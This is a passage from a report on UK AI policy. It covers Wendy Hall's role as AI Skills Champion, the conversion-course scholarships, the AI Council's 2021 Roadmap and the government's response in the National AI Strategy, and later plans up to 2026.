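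The first phase was also less focused on the UK workforce than the government had intended. Universities gave 371 of its 952 scholarships to international students, who are less likely to stay and work in the UK. The government limited the second phase to UK students.

### The skills and diversity working group

Apart from the champion's title, Hall's only formal role in AI skills was leading the AI Council's working group on the subject from September 2019. At the Council's first meeting, members discussed schools, online learning, visas for foreign specialists and people that a fast-changing job market might leave behind. By December the group had added diversity to its name. It was interested in professional training, training for teachers and whether employers could spend their apprenticeship levy on AI skills.

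In March 2020 the AI Council recorded that the group would organise its work as projects, beginning with one on diversity. The group planned to ask people working on AI skills for their experience and suggestions, and then decide what to do. The pandemic began that month, and none of the Council's three publications was a report by this group. Its ideas appeared most clearly in the AI Roadmap of January 2021, which called for a ten-year programme of advanced AI training.

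The government announced the conversion courses in June 2019, before the group formed. The group may have helped to win the second round of scholarships in 2022, but the minutes do not show that it did.

### Hall's case for a more diverse workforce

Hall was arguing for more women in computing long before she worked on AI policy. She said in Business Reporter's *Building an ethical technological future* that she wrote her first paper on the subject in 1987. As Skills Champion, she told a policy conference that diversity in AI was "getting worse rather than better", according to AI Business' *Women in AI at similar levels to women in computing*. She cited an Alan Turing Institute finding that women made up 22% of the UK's data and AI professionals, which shows a wide gap but not whether it is growing.

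Her main argument is that AI affects everyone, so a narrow group should not design it. In a March 2023 talk, she said, "If it's not diverse, it's not ethical" (City, University of London, *An internet with a global standard and global protocols*, 2023).

That goes too far as a general rule, because a diverse team can still build a harmful system and a team of similar people can test its work carefully for bias. The weaker claim that diverse teams are more likely to notice bias in an algorithm is easier to defend. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reached that conclusion, and it is a good reason to want diverse teams.

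Hall also wanted the state to pay for change. In *Four internets, maybe more*, a podcast from BCS, the professional body for computing, she said she would like people from under-represented groups to be paid to take degree courses. The scholarships came close to this, and in *Embedding AI everywhere and at every level* she called them "incredibly successful in promoting diversity". The evidence supports her on the diversity of students, but it is still unknown whether the scholarships changed the workforce.

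Some people in industry doubted the emphasis on specialist degrees. When the government launched its 2019 package, one commentator told FE News that expertise in a single technical skill could soon become obsolete, and that adaptability mattered more. Hall partly agreed. She wanted skills training at every level, including schools and apprenticeships, and told the policy conference that people should not need a master's degree for some AI jobs. But the programmes that grew out of her review were nearly all for postgraduates.

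### What survives in 2026

The conversion courses have continued since their public funding ended. By 2024–25 there were 70 of them at 31 universities and colleges, and they enrolled about a third of all postgraduate AI and data science students in England. Most universities expect to keep running the courses, but the courses depend heavily on fees from overseas students, and several universities reported weaker overseas demand that year.

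The government's scholarships ended as planned in 2025, and universities told CRAC that they would offer very few of their own. Several warned that their courses might become less diverse. Their concern seems justified, because their students without scholarships were hardly more diverse than students on other courses.

Companies have funded few of the scholarships. In 2022 the director of the Office for AI said he expected them to cover a quarter of the cost of the second round, according to Tech Monitor, but they mostly offered mentoring and placements. By the end, companies had funded 12 scholarships and the government 1,578.

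The industry-funded Masters programme reached its final year in 2021–22. The original doctoral centres planned five intakes, starting in 2019, so their last students should now be nearing the end of their PhDs. Training AI scientists remains part of national policy and has its own section in the 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, which BCS summarises in *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Employers still worry about the supply of skills, and the CBI, which represents British businesses, has warned that the UK could fall behind other countries without urgent action.

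## The 2021 AI Roadmap and the National AI Strategy

The AI Council published its *AI Roadmap* on 6 January 2021, and the government published its National AI Strategy on 22 September. The Roadmap was an advisory document that made 16 recommendations but gave no total cost for them. It stated that it was "not a draft strategy". The Council wanted the government to write one because somebody had to decide which proposals came first and when. The Strategy was the government's plan, and ministers presented it to Parliament with a list of actions and rough dates.

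### How the Council wrote the Roadmap

According to Hall, the Council produced the Roadmap on request, to cover the next five years. The UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap* (2021) records that members began it in June 2020 as a set of slides. That September they split into groups to discuss how to give it the most impact. The Council's minutes show that they talked about concentrating on areas with less government support and about letting the public comment. They also worked with UK Research and Innovation to align the Roadmap with the funder's review of AI.

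The Council had put out an open call for outside help in October 2019, and more than 450 people had answered. It said the Roadmap reflected its own views and those of over 100 other experts. The acknowledgements list 20 Council members and 32 other people, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser.

Hall was one of the 20. Her employer, the University of Southampton, said in *Dame Wendy Hall welcomes new UK AI Council Roadmap* (2021) that she had "contributed significantly", but members did not sign individual chapters, so neither the skills chapter nor the data chapter can safely be attributed to her. Her influence was probably greatest on skills, since she led that working group. She also says she chaired the Council's joint study with the Ada Lovelace Institute on legal ways of looking after data, and the Roadmap asks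 for guidelines on the three kinds of arrangement the study covered: trusts, cooperatives and contracts. But the government credited that study to the Council's data group, which Neil Lawrence led.

### What the Council recommended

The Council grouped its recommendations under four pillars, with three on research, development and innovation, three on skills and diversity, four on data, infrastructure and public trust, and six on the adoption of AI across the economy. Overall, it advised the government to "double down" on what already worked.

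On skills, the Council asked for a ten-year programme of advanced training covering research fellowships, PhDs, industry-funded Masters courses and degree-level apprenticeships. The 2017 review had proposed all of these except the apprenticeships. The Council thought unmet demand could justify five to ten times as many places as the review had, but did not say which of the review's figures it meant. If it meant the 300 Masters students and 200 extra PhD places, that would be 1,500 to 3,000 Masters students and 1,000 to 2,000 extra PhD places.

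The Council gave no source for this estimate. Later enrolments on the conversion courses suggest plenty of demand from students, at least those from overseas. Demand from employers was weaker, as the shortage of company sponsors for the industry Masters showed.

The proposals for everyone else were mostly new. The Council wanted every child to leave school with a basic sense of how AI works, enough to ask sensible questions about a product and notice its risks. It expected changes to the curriculum to take perhaps a decade, so it suggested starting with training and materials for teachers. Adults would have an online academy with reliable introductory courses, ideally leading to a recognised qualification, and companies would get tax relief for retraining staff. Hall and Pesenti had also recommended online courses, but theirs were for people who already had science or technology qualifications.

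On data, the Council kept the review's aim of making sharing easier and added much more about public consent. It wanted standard data-sharing agreements that companies could adapt, and a leading role for the Office for National Statistics in governing new sources of data. Members also floated a Public Interest Data Bill with three parts:

- clear information about when and how organisations use automated decisions
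- a right for the public to give meaningful input
- the power to enforce sanctions

This went well beyond the 2017 review, which had asked only for guidance on explaining AI decisions. The Council argued that individual consent is not enough, because existing law protects individuals while companies make money from data about whole groups of people. It also suggested commissioning an independent body to advise on how AI governance should develop. The Council proposed some of the stronger public safeguards in either document, even though Hall and Pesenti had kept ethics out of its remit.

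Other additions included work on climate change and defence, and "moonshots", which are ambitious, high-risk research programmes with a specific goal. The Council also wanted regional centres linked to the Alan Turing Institute and assured long-term funding for the institute, whose chief executive was a Council member.

### The Lords ask for a strategy too

Three weeks before the Roadmap came out, a House of Lords committee also called for a national strategy. The committee was following up a 2018 Lords inquiry, and its main complaint was poor coordination, according to the UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). It wanted faster progress on data trusts and a Cabinet committee on AI, whose first task would be to commission and approve a five-year strategy.

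The agreement between the Lords and the Council is a little less impressive than it looks, because Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the original inquiry, was one of the outside experts the Council thanked.

Ministers replied in February 2021, in the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and committed to very little. They were "currently considering" a written strategy, in which they would consider whether to have a Cabinet committee. In their covering letter they were more positive, writing that they were working with the Council to "embed" recommendations that the response described as still under consideration.

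The Lords got their strategy that September. They had to wait until November 2026 for a Prime Minister to announce the Cabinet committee.

### The Council's part in the Strategy

Civil servants in the Office for AI wrote the Strategy, and the Council supplied evidence and feedback. In May 2021 officials presented the emerging themes to Council members, who responded. According to the UK AI Council's *Minutes* (2021), the Office planned to keep working with members, particularly on diversity and public trust.

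The Council then ran a survey with the Turing Institute, which drew more than 400 responses. Officials used the results in the Strategy. For instance, 81% of respondents saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping top AI specialists, and only 18% thought enough training was available to the existing workforce. The respondents worked in or around AI, and many would have gained from more public spending on it.

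On 9 September, thirteen days before publication, officials presented the three pillars and the actions under each. The UK AI Council's *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021) record that members discussed the timing, the overall story and how the Strategy would fit with the coming Spending Review, in which the Treasury would set departments' budgets. By then it was probably too late for large changes. Hall attended both meetings.

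### What the government accepted

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) set out a ten-year plan with three pillars: investing in the long-term needs of the AI sector, spreading the benefits of AI to every industry and region, and governing AI effectively. The table compares the strategy with the Council's main proposals, using "softened" in the same sense as before.

| The Council's proposal | What the Strategy contains | Result |
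|---|---|---|
| A national AI strategy | The Strategy itself | Adopted |
| Ten years of advanced training, with five to ten times the 2017 places | Existing PhDs, Masters and fellowships continue; no target for places | Softened |
| Close tracking of diversity | Existing courses and scholarships continue | Softened |
| AI literacy for everyone | Support for AI teaching in schools; better careers information | Softened |
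| An online academy for AI | Nothing | Dropped |
| Regional centres around the Turing Institute, with assured funding | A national network with the institute as its hub; no funding guarantee | Softened |
| Standard agreements and legal guidelines for sharing data | A policy framework on access to data, including support for data trusts | Softened |
| A law on transparency, public input and sanctions for automated decisions | A transparency standard for government | Softened |
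| An independent body to advise on AI governance | A White Paper written by the Office for AI | Dropped |
| A leading role in international standards | A pilot AI Standards Hub and more work in standards bodies | Adopted |
| AI for health, defence and net zero | Separate strategies for health and defence; research funding for net zero | Adopted |

The government accepted Council proposals that fitted work already under way in departments, but held back where the Council wanted guaranteed money, a new law or an independent adviser. Ministers had responded to the 2017 review in much the same way.

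The government returned to one of the review's dropped recommendations, a right to mine published research, although the Council had not asked for it. It promised a consultation on copyright, including text and data mining. That consultation led to the broad exception the government announced in 2022 and then abandoned.

The government also said in the Strategy that it would "renew and strengthen" the Council's role, and that members would help to hold the government to account for the actions it had promised. The Council met for the last time 21 months later.

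### Safety and long-term risk

The Council wrote at length about safe and trustworthy AI, by which it mostly meant systems that people could understand, check and challenge. It suggested a moonshot on safe and explainable AI, and independent ethics committees for automated public services. It also told the government to plan for the next 10 to 50 years. But the Roadmap has no passage on catastrophic risk or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

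The National AI Strategy said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a very capable system whose goals conflict with what people want. The government's first concern was still the effects of existing systems, but it took the "firm stance" that it should watch the technology closely and steer it in a safe direction. The Strategy cited *Human Compatible*, a book on the subject by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Roadmap left the subject out, although the AI Council had consulted Russell when preparing it.

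Three actions followed from this. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, the government would set up ways to spot safety problems early, and officials would work with national security staff and researchers on preventing catastrophes. The last was in the slowest category, "next 12 months and beyond", and none had its own budget. Even so, the statement was unusually direct for a government in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It is also the clearest example of an important part of the Strategy that did not come from the Roadmap.

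### Criticism over money, delivery and regulation

Critics soon pointed out that the ten-year plan focused mostly on the short term. Middleton (2021), in *National AI Strategy*, wrote the day after the Strategy was published that most of the detail covered only the next 12 months. The Strategy's summary supports his point, as 25 of its 38 actions were due within a year.

The government listed more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014 but did not set an overall budget for the decade ahead, perhaps because the Spending Review was only weeks away.

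That autumn the Chancellor announced funding for 2,000 more scholarships for conversion courses, and in spring 2022 the government added 1,000 PhD places. Those places would double the 1,000 at the existing doctoral centres, but the Council had wanted a five- to tenfold rise.

The digital department's own chief scientific adviser, Tom Rodden, told a meeting at the Royal Society in February 2022 that the UK needed to add to the £2.3 billion, according to *Delivering the AI Strategy* (Elliott, 2022).

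The government was also slow to say how it would carry out the Strategy. It had promised detailed, measurable plans by the end of 2021. When the Lords debated their follow-up report in May 2022, the minister, Lord Parkinson, still referred to a "forthcoming AI action plan", as Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th May 2022* (2022) records. In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones called the Strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on" but said the government still needed a way to coordinate AI policy at the highest level. The government published the action plan that July.

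He was more critical about regulation, because he was still waiting for the White Paper the government had promised for early 2022. In 2018 ministers thought existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. In the Strategy they admitted that this could lead to gaps and contradictory rules, and offered three main options: removing some existing rules, keeping the sector-by-sector approach, or adding principles that applied to every sector.

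Lord Clement-Jones wanted some common rules, especially on transparency and accountability. This was a change of emphasis from the Lords' report of December 2020, which had said that cross-cutting regulation could not yet deal with AI's problems. Lord Parkinson replied that the government was considering common principles and would publish the White Paper later in 2022. It appeared in March 2023, about a year late, and combined common principles with reliance on existing regulators.

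The two also disagreed about data trusts. Lord Clement-Jones saw "too little recent progress", particularly on their legal structure. Lord Parkinson pointed to new pilots run by the University of Cambridge and the Open Data Institute, and to more than £1 million for two research projects. The Strategy had gone further and said that the institute's earlier research had "established a repeatable model". This was a generous description, since the first three pilots had not produced a working trust.

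### What Hall said about the two documents

Hall, who had worked on the Roadmap as a member of the AI Council, was "really excited" to see it and thought it vital to "keep our foot firmly on the accelerator" on skills and diversity.

Hall was just as supportive of the Strategy. At the Royal Society meeting she presented the Roadmap as its basis, and stressed that the UK's aim was to "remain" an AI superpower, since she considered it one already. In an article that year she said, more accurately, that the Office for AI had produced the Strategy "working with us and others". The Roadmap supplied its central idea and many of its themes, but the section on AGI and the options for regulation came from elsewhere.

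Hall also called data trusts "a key element" of the Strategy. They appear in the text, but none of the 29 numbered actions mentions them by name.

Her one real criticism was of government funding. She wrote that AI needed long-term investment, which was "not something the UK is terribly good at", because governments tend to fund a programme for five years and then expect business to take over. The Council had asked for ten-year commitments to avoid this, but the government had not made them.

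### What replaced the Strategy

The Strategy was meant to last until 2031, but newer plans overtook it well before then. From 2023 Rishi Sunak's government concentrated on the safety of the most powerful models. In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Ministers had asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write it, as they had asked outsiders for advice on AI in 2017, and he made 50 recommendations.

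The new plan put more weight on computing power and on British AI companies. By April 2026 the government had announced AI growth zones (areas chosen for data centres) and set up a sovereign AI unit to back AI development in the UK, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

Hall told the committee that the UK's role was still the one she and Pesenti had described in 2017, built on data, skills, adoption and leadership. She also saw an opening in AI assurance, the testing and evaluation of AI products before release. The Strategy had identified assurance as a promising industry in 2021, but Hall gave most of the credit to the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the government's safety work in 2023.

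Lawrence was more critical, and wanted more help for ordinary organisations to use AI. He cited a project in which Cambridge and Liverpool universities helped council planning officers in South Cambridgeshire build their own AI tools for about £20,000. Four months later, he said, there were big announcements that Google would solve planning across the country. Hall agreed that much of what the UK needed would not take massive funding.

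The AI Taskforce is now responsible for national AI strategy. Its chair, Lord (Patrick) Vallance, helped with the Roadmap, and the Council thanked him for it.
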